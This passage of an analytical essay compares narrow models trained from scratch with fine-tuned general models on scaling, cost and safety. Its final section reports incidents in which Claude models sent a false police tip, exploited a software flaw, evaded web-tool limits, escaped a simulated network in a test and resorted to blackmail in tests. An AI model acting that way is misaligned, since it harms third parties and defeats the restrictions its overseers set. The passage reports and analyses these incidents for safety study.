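- D_T is the effective data transferred, meaning the extra Python, in characters, that a model trained from scratch would need to match the pretrained one
- D_F is the Python used for fine-tuning, also in characters
- N is the number of weights in the model, leaving out those that encode words and their positions
- k, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. For transfer from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

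For a model with 40 million weights, a size the team tested, and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 142 million characters, or 475 times the fine-tuning data. With 3 million characters, D_T rises to about 215 million, which is only 72 times the fine-tuning data. Ten times as much task data therefore raises the absolute value of pretraining by about half, but reduces its value relative to the data the developer already has by a factor of 10^(1 − α), or about 6.6.

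The formula's constants are rough, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single prediction. Hernandez and colleagues illustrate their method with the same model and 300,000 characters, and on their graph D_T is about 1,000 times D_F, twice the ratio the formula gives.

Related pretraining data helped more than unrelated data. When half the pretraining text was code in languages other than Python, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. For the small model with 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 546 million characters, nearly four times the figure for text alone. Hernandez and colleagues had expected other programming languages to help even more, and concluded that it is best to train entirely on the target data if there is enough of it.

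When there was plenty of Python training data, pretraining hurt small models. Some pretrained models never caught up with models trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of their size would normally need. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, as if the weights had become too rigid to absorb new information. They had not tuned their training settings for Python, so better settings might have removed the effect. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) studies a related problem and uses a two-layer linear model to analyse when further pretraining starts to make the fine-tuned model worse.

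### What newer laws change

The 2021 experiments tested transfer only to Python and used models that are tiny by current standards. Later work also measured transfer and found that the constants, and even the direction of some effects, depend on the field.

In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) fitted the same formula to electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They pretrained models on 2.3 million recordings with expert labels, then fine-tuned them on six other tasks. The exponent on task data was 1.78, 1.85 and 2.59 for three tasks closely related to the pretraining, and 0.42 for detecting structural heart disease, which is less closely related.

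When the exponent is above 1, the benefit of pretraining grows faster than the task data, which reverses the earlier pattern. Doubling the task data multiplies the benefit by about 3.4 at an exponent of 1.78, compared with 1.3 at 0.42. The exponent on model size was negative on all six tasks, so smaller models gained relatively more, whereas larger models did in the Python experiments. Li and colleagues estimated these exponents from smoothed curves for one family of models, and exponents as high as 2.59 are unlikely to hold far beyond the data they used. Still, a developer can't assume that the benefit of pretraining always shrinks relative to the task data as that data grows.

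*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) examined several language datasets and included a "transfer gap" in its scaling law, meaning the part of the error that task data can remove but more pretraining cannot. Where the gap is large, money is better spent on collecting task data than on a longer pretraining run.

Transfer can also work better in one direction than in the other. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) estimated how much training on each kind of scan helps with every other kind, and used the estimates to split a fixed training budget among the kinds of scan. At one budget, this split gave an average error of 0.0451, compared with 0.0799 when the same method ignored transfer between kinds of scan.

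*Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) gives another law, for when a developer should stop pretraining one model on everything and split it into specialists for 16 domains. Larger models need more shared training before a split is worthwhile. As the total training budget grows, shared training should take a smaller fraction of it but a larger absolute amount. For a developer with a lot of computing power, this favours some general training followed by a great deal of specialised training, rather than either alone.

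### Experiments that change only the pretraining

In most comparisons between a narrow model and a foundation model, the two also differ in size, date or computing power. The geometry system AlphaGeometry2 allows a much cleaner comparison. It solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils. A language model suggests extra points to add to the diagram, and a symbolic engine works out everything that follows by fixed rules. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that the full system solved 42 of 50 problems from 2000 to 2024. The language model was trained on about 300 million theorems, which a program generated from random diagrams without using any problems written by people.

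The Google DeepMind team trained a language model with 3.3 billion weights from scratch on these theorems. They also fine-tuned a Gemini model of the same size, already pretrained on public mathematical data. The pretrained model started with a lower error, but after 200 billion tokens the two models' errors had converged, and they solved about the same number of IMO problems.

This is only one task, and a favourable one for training from scratch. The symbolic engine could solve 16 of the 50 problems without a language model, and a test of 50 problems can easily miss a small difference in skill. The two models suggested slightly different points, and using both in the same search solved more problems than either could alone, so pretraining still contributed something even though it didn't produce a stronger model.

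*Transfer learning from first-principles calculations to experiments with chemistry-informed domain transformation* (2025) describes models that were pretrained on theoretical calculations and then used to predict the results of chemical experiments. With around 100 experimental examples, the pretrained models beat one trained from scratch. When a large artificial dataset replaced the experiments, the model trained from scratch did better than a pretrained model with most of its weights frozen, because the frozen weights could not adapt. A pretrained model free to change all its weights did well in both cases.

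A program could generate as many training examples as AlphaGeometry2 needed by inventing theorems and proving them. Few tasks allow this. A hospital can't generate more cases of a rare disease, and a simulator is only as accurate as the theory it is based on.

### Specialists and general models, domain by domain

**Protein structure.** Specialist systems still lead. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and China's National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single-protein structure, at the latest CASP contest, held in Rome in late 2026. Their system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects the best of the structures they produce. According to Randolph's August 2026 article *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, DeepMind disbanded the team because the system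 had largely accomplished its task.

General models are getting better at the task, but they depend on reference data. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested leading coding agents, which are general models that write and run their own programs. They predicted structures reasonably well when they could search databases of known sequences and structures, but much worse when they could not. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

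**Chess and Go.** The strongest players are specialised programs such as Stockfish for chess and KataGo for Go, which combine search with networks trained only on the game. Comparisons without search are more informative because they depend on what the network itself has learned. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) trained a chess-only model with 210 million weights on about a billion human games. The model reached a rating of 1837 Elo, the usual scale of playing strength, against a weakened Stockfish. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) reports that ChessLLM, a general language model with three billion weights, fine-tuned for chess, reached 1530 even with ten samples to draw on. The 300-point gap is only approximate because the ratings come from different tests and years, but the general model shows no sign of an advantage despite being over ten times larger.

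Game-playing programs can learn from scratch because a random player sometimes wins and the rules determine who has won. A network with random weights would almost never produce a legal brief or a long computer program worth rewarding. For this reason, as Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, developers always start reinforcement learning for language models from a pretrained model.

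However, that pretraining does not have to be general. Shen and colleagues took chess models with between five million and one billion weights through the same stages as a modern chatbot, without using any natural language. The models first learned to predict moves in human games, using a vocabulary of only 81 symbols, and then learned to "reason" by writing out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they practised on puzzles and were rewarded only if every move in the solution was right.

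The better a model was at predicting human moves after the first stage, the better it solved puzzles after the last. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning could bring out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced some wrong ones. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share of computing power for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A narrow model can therefore have a long pretraining stage of its own if its domain has enough data. The data in this case recorded how people play chess, but not how they judge an AI.

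**Weather.** Some weather models learn only from records of the atmosphere. One of them, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, was trained on about four decades of records and beat the leading European physics-based forecast on most measures in 2023. These models compete mainly with physics simulations and other weather models, so their success shows that this task doesn't require general text, but not whether general text would help.

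**Finance.** The usual example of a specialized model losing to general ones is BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights that the financial-data company Bloomberg announced in 2023. GPT-4 soon did better on most of the financial tests on which researchers compared them. This is weak evidence about the effect of general pretraining, because both models had it. About half of BloombergGPT's training text was general, so it was not a narrow model in the sense used here. GPT-4 was probably also trained with far more computing power, and BloombergGPT's large collection of financial text did not make up for the differences between the models.

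Further training on specialist text can still improve a good general model. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers continued pretraining Qwen models on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text. For a fixed amount of computing power, the specialised versions beat the general ones at every size from 1.5 to 14 billion weights, and the advantage grew with size. The researchers measured only how much probability the models gave to the right answers in multiple-choice tests, which captures professional skill only in part.

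**Competitive programming.** OpenAI entered a specialised system, o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. To build it, OpenAI trained its general model o1 further on programming and added hand-written strategies for choosing which solutions to submit. The system placed around the middle of the field. OpenAI's next general model, o3, later scored high enough for a gold medal on the same problems without those strategies. Here too, both systems had general pretraining, and o3 was a stronger model with more training, so the result is evidence against hand-written strategies but not against narrow data.

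**Mathematics.** General models have caught up fastest here. The AlphaGeometry2 paper, published in February 2025, reported that OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini reasoning model solved none of the 50 geometry problems. By December, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* that InternGeometry, their system based on a general language model, solved 44, two more than AlphaGeometry2. It used about 13,000 geometry examples, some 23,000 times fewer than AlphaGeometry2.

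The saving in task data is impressive, though the count excludes any geometry in the earlier training of the underlying model, InternThinker-32B. The higher score is weaker evidence for general pretraining, because InternGeometry had other advantages. It has 32 billion weights, can take 200 steps on each attempt and had up to 256 attempts per problem. Zhao and colleagues also built a new symbolic engine with a larger library of theorems. The two problems that InternGeometry solved and AlphaGeometry2 did not, one from 2018 and one from 2023, are the same two that the AlphaGeometry2 team said its system missed because its engine lacked the necessary techniques, so the better engine could account for the whole lead.

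Research mathematics is different. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's general model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). AlphaGeometry2 could not state that problem, because its language describes points, lines and circles and does not cover inequalities. Such a proof draws on many branches of mathematics, and no one knows in advance which it will need, so it is hard to say what a narrow training set would contain. The proof doesn't measure the benefit of general pretraining, since no one has trained an otherwise identical model without it, but it does show that the leading systems for open-ended mathematics are now general.

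| Domain | Task data | Quality of the scorer | Leading kind of system in late 2026 | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Many measured structures, billions of sequences | High: laboratory measurement | Specialist (EnsembleFold) | Human text is not needed; general agents rely on databases |
| Chess and Go | Unlimited, through self-play | Exact: the rules | Specialist (Stockfish, KataGo) | No visible benefit from general pretraining |
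| Weather | Decades of global records | High: later observations | Specialist | Human text is not needed; no close test of whether it helps |
| Finance | Large collections of text | Mixed: markets, or human labels | General | Confounded, as BloombergGPT also had general pretraining |
| Competitive programming | Large amounts of public code | High: hidden tests | General | Confounded by date and computing power |
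| Olympiad geometry | Unlimited, from a generator | Exact: a symbolic engine | Close between the two kinds | Pretraining saves task data but may not raise the final score |
| Research mathematics | Little on any one open problem | Exact, once in a form a computer can check | General (Claude) | No narrow equivalent to compare |

Narrow models lead on tasks where there is plenty of data, answers can be scored exactly, and each answer takes a fixed form, such as a move, a set of coordinates or a map of temperatures. General models do better when the task consists of language or code, or when nobody can say beforehand what knowledge a solution will require. Exact scoring alone does not make a narrow model competitive, since general models also lead in research mathematics, where answers can be scored exactly.

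### Breadth within one science

Some models fall between those trained for a single task and those trained on the whole internet. They learn from a broad range of data within one science and are then used for many tasks in it. They are a useful test of how much breadth a skill needs, because they are trained in two stages, like a foundation model, but on little or no human text.

The Arc Institute's Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. Without further training, it can predict which mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, are likely to be harmful. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 was trained on the sequences, structures and functions of billions of proteins, and it generated a fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58% identical to that of its nearest known relative. Microsoft's Aurora was trained on more than a million hours of weather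 and climate data, and its developers then adapted it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical storms.

These systems show that a model can transfer skills between tasks without training on internet text. ESM3's training data does include some human language, in the form of keywords from descriptions of function that biologists wrote, but these contain very little about how anyone evaluates an AI. The systems also differ from their rivals in size and training, so their results alone cannot show how much their breadth contributed.

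A study in particle physics is a better controlled test. High-energy particle collisions produce jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, and physicists want to know what kind of particle started each one. In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 12 sizes to sort simulated jets into ten types. Some networks started from random weights, and others had first trained on 25.6 million simulated jets from one of four collections of equal size but different content. The narrowest collection contained only jets from light quarks, gluons and similar ordinary sources, while the broadest also included jets from the decay of hypothetical heavy particles.

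Pretraining on the narrowest collection reduced the error but left the scaling almost unchanged. Pretraining on the broader collections lowered the error at every model size, with a greater benefit for larger models. It also changed how best to spend more computing power. If C is the computing budget and N\* the best model size for it, then

N\* ∝ C^a

where a was 0.517 for training from scratch, 0.526 after the narrowest pretraining and 0.224 after the broadest. With ten times the budget, the best model trained from scratch is therefore about 3.3 times larger, while the best broadly pretrained one is only 1.7 times larger and uses the rest of the budget on more data.

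Uslu and colleagues point out that their broader collections were also closer to the final task, because hypothetical particles decay into jets with several prongs, like many of those the network had to recognise. They could not separate the effect of breadth from the effect of this similarity. The models trained from scratch had also seen a quarter less data in total, but the comparison between the four collections is sound. Every jet in those collections came from a physics simulator, so any benefit from breadth did not come from text.

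More pretraining data of this kind does not always help. *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science* (2026) varied the number of pretraining jets from 100,000 to 100 million for seven pretraining methods. With plenty of labelled task data, more pretraining data nearly always improved the result. With only 10,000 labelled jets, most methods showed essentially no improvement as the pretraining set grew, and the choice of method mattered much more than the size of the set. The experiment used one small model, so larger ones may behave differently.

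In medicine, the benefit of pretraining varies a lot between tasks. Li and colleagues compared published heart-recording models on six benchmarks, scored by AUROC (0.5 is guessing). The best pretrained model averaged 0.882 and the best model trained from scratch averaged 0.812. Most of that difference came from unusual tasks. On a standard test of heart-rhythm and conduction problems, the best scores were 0.969 with pretraining and 0.962 without. For predicting a patient's death they were 0.863 and 0.773, and for identifying the patient's sex 0.941 and 0.823. A service that only has to recognise common heart conditions would lose very little by training from scratch.

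Model size confounds this comparison, because the best pretrained model had 91 million weights and the best one trained from scratch had about half a million. But larger models trained from scratch, including one with 62 million weights, did worse than the small one, so size alone does not explain the gap. Li and colleagues also cite a model with 3.8 million weights that matched or beat pretrained models more than 20 times its size.

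Careful work on a small model can close the gap in other fields too. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024) compared foundation models for genomics, satellite imaging and time-series forecasting with models trained only on each task. The foundation models did not beat properly tuned simpler models in any of the three fields. In time series, a decades-old type of linear forecaster beat every openly available foundation model once it could use a longer history. Even with less task data, only one or two pretrained models per field did better than the simpler ones. The study predates Evo 2, and newer models may do better, but it suggests that some of the reported benefit of pretraining comes from comparing carefully built foundation models with poorly tuned alternatives.

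## What does it cost to train and run a separate model for each task?

Suppose an organisation wants to run K different AI services. If it trains a narrow model from scratch for each one, its total cost is

C(scratch) = Σ (D + T + n·q)

If it fine-tunes one foundation model K times, the total is

C(shared) = P + Σ (d + f + n·g)

Each sum runs over the K services, and the letters stand for:

- P, the cost of general pretraining, which occurs once however many services share the model
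- D and d, the cost of collecting task data for training from scratch and for fine-tuning
- T and f, the cost of training from scratch and of fine-tuning
- n, the number of queries a service answers in its lifetime
- q and g, the cost of answering one query with the narrow model and with the fine-tuned one

Sharing general pretraining saves a lot of money when each service would otherwise need its own. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that training one language model took about 250,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and cost roughly €500,000. Fine-tuning and alignment accounted for only about 4,000 of those hours, or €8,000. Ten organisations that each repeated the whole process would spend about €5 million in total, compared with about €572,000 if they shared everything except fine-tuning and alignment.

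Most developers pay less still, because someone else has already paid for P. *μpscaling small models* (2026) treats the cost of training a freely available model as sunk. For example, Thinking Machines released the weights of its model Inkling in July 2026 and offered a platform for fine-tuning it, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Companies that keep their weights private charge for fine-tuning and queries, as *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) explains, so their customers pay part of P through f and g.

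A narrow model doesn't need anything like P, though. Its training cost depends on the task, and for some tasks it is tiny.

### Published training costs

*ScaleFold* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2024) cut the first stage of AlphaFold 2's training from a week to 10 hours by spreading it over 2,080 NVIDIA H100 chips, for a total of about 20,800 GPU-hours. An H100 cost about $2 an hour to rent in December 2025, according to *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), so that stage would cost about $42,000. OpenFold3-preview 2, a newer system that predicts how several molecules fit together, took 86,016 H100-hours, according to *STORM* (2026). Models that design proteins can cost much less. The one in *Emyx* (2026) took 682 hours on H200s, a newer chip.

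The compute needed to train a weather model depends heavily on its design. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) lists three training stages for FourCastNet 3, totaling 89,600 GPU-hours. Choi and Hong (2026), in *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution*, trained their model Astra from scratch in 448 GPU-hours. Astra forecasts at the same resolution and matches the accuracy of GenCast, a leading Google DeepMind model that took about ten times as much compute to train.

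The cost of training models to play board games has also fallen. AlphaZero learned chess in nine hours, according to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019), but its method needed thousands of Google's AI chips. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained the first version of KataGo in 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a strong chess network from random weights in 2.5 days on eight consumer graphics cards. The experiments in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) used faster cards rented for about 81 cents an hour each, and at that price Braun's run would cost less than $400.

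Training for the strongest play takes much more compute. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) estimates that KataGo's continuing training run had used about 41,500 GPU-days by May 2024, more than 70 times as much as the 2019 run.

Two papers from 2023 give similar costs for training BloombergGPT, Bloomberg's own large language model, but very different computing times. *FinGPT: Open-Source Financial Large Language Models* estimates 1.3 million GPU-hours and about $3 million. *FinGPT: Democratizing Internet-scale Data for Financial Large Language Models* estimates 651,264 GPU-hours, which comes to $2.7 million at its price of $4.10 an hour. The second paper puts the cost of fine-tuning an existing model for finance at $262.

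Fine-tuning a current open model is cheaper still. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports training 108 adapters on models with three to eight billion weights for about $1,012, or $9 each. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists Qwen3-8B, the model RumiFold is built on, at $0.44 per million tokens, so one pass through 100 million tokens would cost $44.

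The table assumes $2 per GPU-hour except for Braun's network, BloombergGPT and the adapter. The chips differ in speed and price, so the costs are rough estimates.

| System | Kind | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun's chess network | Narrow | 480 | Under $400 |
| Astra (weather) | Narrow | 448 | $900 |
| Emyx (protein design) | Narrow | 682 | $1,400 |
| AlphaFold 2, first stage, as rerun by Zhu and colleagues | Narrow | 20,800 | $42,000 |
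| OpenFold3-preview 2 | Narrow | 86,016 | $172,000 |
| FourCastNet 3 (weather) | Narrow | 89,600 | $179,000 |
| BloombergGPT | Half general text | 651,264 to 1.3 million | $2.7–3 million |
| One adapter for an open language model | Fine-tuned | 3.4 | $9 |

Most of these figures cover only the final run, and developers usually need many attempts to get there. *Building Machine Learning Limited Area Models* (2025) reports that the final runs for two regional weather models took 2,880 and 6,656 GPU-hours, while all the experiments together took 34,560 and 70,656. A developer starting a new narrow model should probably budget for ten times the cost of the final run, which would be about $9,000 for something like Astra.

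### The cost of a query

A neural network does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it processes. A narrow network with 10 million weights that uses each weight once does about 20 million operations per answer. A language model with eight billion weights that reads 500 tokens and writes 100 does nearly 10 trillion, or almost half a million times as many. The difference in price is smaller, because running either model also means paying for servers, storage and idle time.

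Smaller models saved a lot of money or time in several comparisons on text tasks. Valdes Gonzalez (2026) found in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* that small fine-tuned models cost 10 to 100 times less to run than large prompted ones, with similar or better accuracy. In *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), a small model trained for legal work extracted information for $0.018 per contract, compared with $0.149 to $0.456 for leading general models. In *Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026), a small model at Walmart sorted 10,000 survey answers in 12 minutes, while GPT-3.5 took six hours.

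But the small models that Valdes Gonzalez and the Walmart team used, such as BERT and RoBERTa, were pretrained on general text. They were cheap because they were small, and a developer can get that saving without training from scratch.

A narrow model is not always cheap to run, either. Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2 needs about one GPU-minute for a protein of 384 residues, not counting the time to search sequence databases. At $2 an hour, that GPU time costs about three cents. In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026), 16,425 short text classifications cost about $71 (less than half a cent each) at the listed price of OpenAI's gpt-5.5, and about $4 on the smaller gpt-5.4-nano.

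Fine-tuned services can also share hardware. *ALTO* (2026) describes a system that runs thousands of adapters for one language model on a single GPU. An organisation with many rarely used services could therefore keep one machine busy, whereas giving each service its own large narrow model might leave several machines idle. Very small narrow models avoid this problem because they can run on ordinary processors.

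### When the narrow model pays for itself

For a single service whose developer does not pay for pretraining directly, the narrow model becomes cheaper after

N\* = (cost of building from scratch − cost of fine-tuning) / (g − q)

queries. Suppose that training from scratch costs $2 million and fine-tuning costs $50,000, and that a query costs $0.0001 with the narrow model and $0.01 with the fine-tuned one. The narrow model then costs $1.95 million more to build and saves $0.0099 per query, so it breaks even after about 197 million queries. A service with a million queries a day would get there in six and a half months.

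These numbers are illustrative, and the answer is very sensitive to them. The next table varies them, using the two OpenAI prices above as examples of what a general model might cost.

| Case | From scratch | Fine-tuning | Narrow query | General query | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $2 million | $50,000 | $0.0001 | $0.01 | 197 million queries |
| General model at gpt-5.5's price | $2 million | $50,000 | $0.0001 | $0.0043 | 464 million |
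| General model at gpt-5.4-nano's price | $2 million | $50,000 | $0.0001 | $0.00024 | 14 billion |
| Inexpensive narrow model | $10,000 | $1,000 | $0.0001 | $0.01 | 909,000 |

At a million queries a day, 14 billion queries would take 38 years. A narrow model that is expensive to train is therefore unlikely to compete on cost with a small, cheap general one. If the general model costs the same per query or less, there are no savings per query to offset the cost of training the narrow model.

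*The Finetuner's Fallacy* gives a break-even point based on real models. A one-billion-weight model whose pretraining included specialist data throughout cost more to train than a three-billion-weight model cost to fine-tune, but less to run. It became cheaper overall after about a trillion tokens of use, or a billion queries of 1,000 tokens each. Both models had general pretraining, so this saving too comes from the smaller model size.

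When a model serves few queries, running it adds little to the total cost. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training the weather model GraphCast took about 2,900 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and that each five-day forecast takes about 0.0011 kilowatt-hours. Four forecasts a day would use less than 2 kilowatt-hours a year. A weather office choosing between models on cost should therefore look mainly at the cost of training, unless it can use a model that someone else has already trained.

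### Data, objectives and retraining

Data can cost far more than computing. Replacing the contents of the Protein Data Bank would cost more than $13 billion, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank*. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* gives an older estimate of about $70,000 for a single structure, which is more than Zhu and colleagues' whole training run would cost at current prices. DeepMind could train AlphaFold 2 cheaply because laboratories had already paid for the experiments and published the results. In 2026 the OpenFold Consortium released OpenFold3's training data and code, so a new developer can skip much of the work of preparing them.

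Generating simulated data also takes energy. *HiRO-ACE* (2025) describes two climate models that learned from a detailed physics simulation. Training them took about 1% as much energy as running the simulation, though scientists can also use the simulation for other purposes.

Fine-tuning doesn't always reduce the cost of data. RumiFold started from a chatbot but still trained on about 1.6 million protein structures. Fine-tuning saves more data on language tasks. According to Mathur and colleagues, a small model needs thousands of labelled examples, while a large one needs one to five per category. Data can be the largest expense even in small fine-tuning projects. In *ML-Agent* (2025), collecting examples accounted for $214 of a $323 budget.

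Labelling training data can also cost more than the queries a local model replaces. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares a model that needs labelled examples with a commercial service that needs none and charges $0.016 per 1,000 decisions. If a developer buys 1,000 labels at an assumed 50 cents each, the local model must make about 31 million decisions to recover the $500, even if it costs nothing to run.

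The developer of a narrow model must also turn the task into an exact objective. This takes skilled work even in chess, where the rules define who has won. Braun left the ends of very long games out of the main training targets and searched them less deeply, so that their noisy positions would not dominate the training data. The network then often failed to finish games it was winning, and during the worst period 27–32% of games reached the move limit. The program filled in the missing results with rough estimates, which made later play worse. Braun also used training loss to decide when a larger network should replace the current one, and the program promoted a network about 270 Elo points weaker. Using direct matches between the two networks instead fixed this. A developer using a language model can often start with written instructions and a few examples, but needs an equally careful objective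 if the model will learn from a grader.

When the task changes, a narrow model may need replacing. AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures, and *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* describes the new model that DeepMind trained to extend the task to DNA, RNA and small molecules. If changes required complete retraining every year, the service in the $2 million example would have to reach 197 million queries every year. With a general model, the developer might only have to rewrite the prompt. But Valdes Gonzalez points out that the provider of a commercial model can change its behaviour or price at any time, so customers also have to do some testing and adjustment.

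### Services for which the narrow build is cheaper

Building a narrow model is most likely to be cheaper when the data already exists or a program can generate it, a formula or measurement can score the output, and the task rarely changes. Weather forecasting, board games and some kinds of protein design meet these conditions. Astra's 15-day forecast contains about 4.7 billion numbers, which would be extremely expensive to write out as text with a language model. Astra produces 50 such forecasts in 34 minutes on one consumer graphics card. For a task like this, a developer can have a model that contains no information about evaluators at no extra cost.

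Training a separate model may also be affordable for simple medical signals. The best heart-recording model trained from scratch had only about half a million weights, so it would cost very little to run. A hospital that already has labelled recordings could probably afford to train one, but a hospital that must pay cardiologists to label its recordings might save money by fine-tuning a pretrained model.

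A video recommendation service can easily handle enough requests for a small narrow model to pay for itself, but the model learns about its evaluators from their clicks. A narrow model can therefore save money and still know about the people who evaluate it.

For most language services, fine-tuning is cheaper than training a model from scratch. There are exceptions, such as the two small software engineering models in *Skill over Scale* (2023), which cost about $374 and $1,600 to train. But even a language model built from scratch is trained on text that people wrote, often for other people to judge, so a developer could pay for a separate model and still get one that contains information about its evaluators.

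## What else changes for safety when a model has learned nothing about people?

Besides lacking information about evaluators, a narrow model trained from scratch has fewer skills than a chatbot, can't follow instructions in words, and hasn't been trained on people's opinions. Some of these differences make it safer, but others make it harder to control. Most would remain even if AlphaFold 2's weights contained a full account of the CASP contest, so we shouldn't attribute every accident that a narrow model avoids to its lack of information about evaluators.

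### Accidents that need general skills

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one of the pages had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the site contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

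A narrow model is safe from this kind of accident because it lacks general skills. To send that tip, Haiku had to read English, work out what the form was for and write what a witness might write. AlphaFold 2 could do none of this, even if someone connected it to the internet by mistake. Haiku didn't need to know anything about its own evaluators, so it could have sent the same tip if Anthropic had removed only that knowledge.

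The tip was one of several incidents that Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four groups. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

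A more serious case came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It asked another model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the simulation and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and were working without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses in its general releases, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

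Developers can also restrict what a general model does without removing its skills. Anthropic had cut off web access in all its internal tests by the time it published its October report, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). But the model still has those skills if a restriction fails, and customers often want restrictions loosened because an assistant that can't use the web is much less useful. If a narrow model's restrictions fail, it has few other skills to use.

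A narrow model's training data also contains no stories about AI. Some earlier Claude models resorted to blackmail in tests, and Anthropic believes the original cause was internet text "portraying AI as evil and self-preserving", as heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports. If that is right, a model trained only on proteins or weather has no such character to imitate. This benefit, too, is separate from the model's ignorance of its evaluators, because a story about a murderous computer contains no information about graders.

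### Is a narrow model easier to inspect?

In 2019, Scott Garrabrant argued for keeping models ignorant of people mainly because this preserves an independent audit. He gave a different reason in a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah. Suppose developers can partly see what a model is reasoning about. If the model is supposed to reason about people, they must tell legitimate reasoning about people from plans to manipulate them, and the two look much alike. If it is supposed to reason only about physics, any sign that it is modeling people is a warning. Garrabrant thought that with 20 years of hard work researchers might learn to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but he had no hope that they could tell honest uses of a human model from manipulative ones.

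There is little direct evidence yet for that guess about future tools. Current probes offer some indirect support, since researchers have struggled to tell whether a chatbot's activations reflect the purpose of a prompt or only its layout. For a narrow model, developers can do something simpler and look at the training data. They can list every Protein Data Bank entry that went into AlphaFold 2, whereas nobody can read a web-scale collection of text.

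A narrow model's outputs are also easier to check, at least for validity. A chess position never has more than 218 legal moves, and a short program can reject any illegal move. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token replies, and no program can sort all the acceptable ones from the rest.

But a legal move can still be terrible. Researchers have trained opponents that reliably beat even KataGo by exploiting a flaw in how it judges encircled groups of stones. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested three defences, and newly trained attackers defeated all of them. Go has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so nobody can verify a Go network by testing it on every one. Training KataGo only on Go limits the harm from its failures to lost games, but does not make those failures easy to find in advance.

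### Instructions, norms and visible reasoning

Users steer Evo, a model trained on the DNA of bacteria and similar organisms, by prompting it with DNA. Genes with related functions tend to sit close together in these organisms, so a user can supply the DNA that surrounds a known gene, and Evo may continue it with a new gene that does a similar job. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes a first test of this ability, in which researchers gave Evo parts of common bacterial genes to complete.

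Prompting a model with DNA is an effective way to request a function, but there is no DNA sequence for "avoid anything that would harm a patient". The developer has to build that requirement into the training data or the objective, or filter the results.

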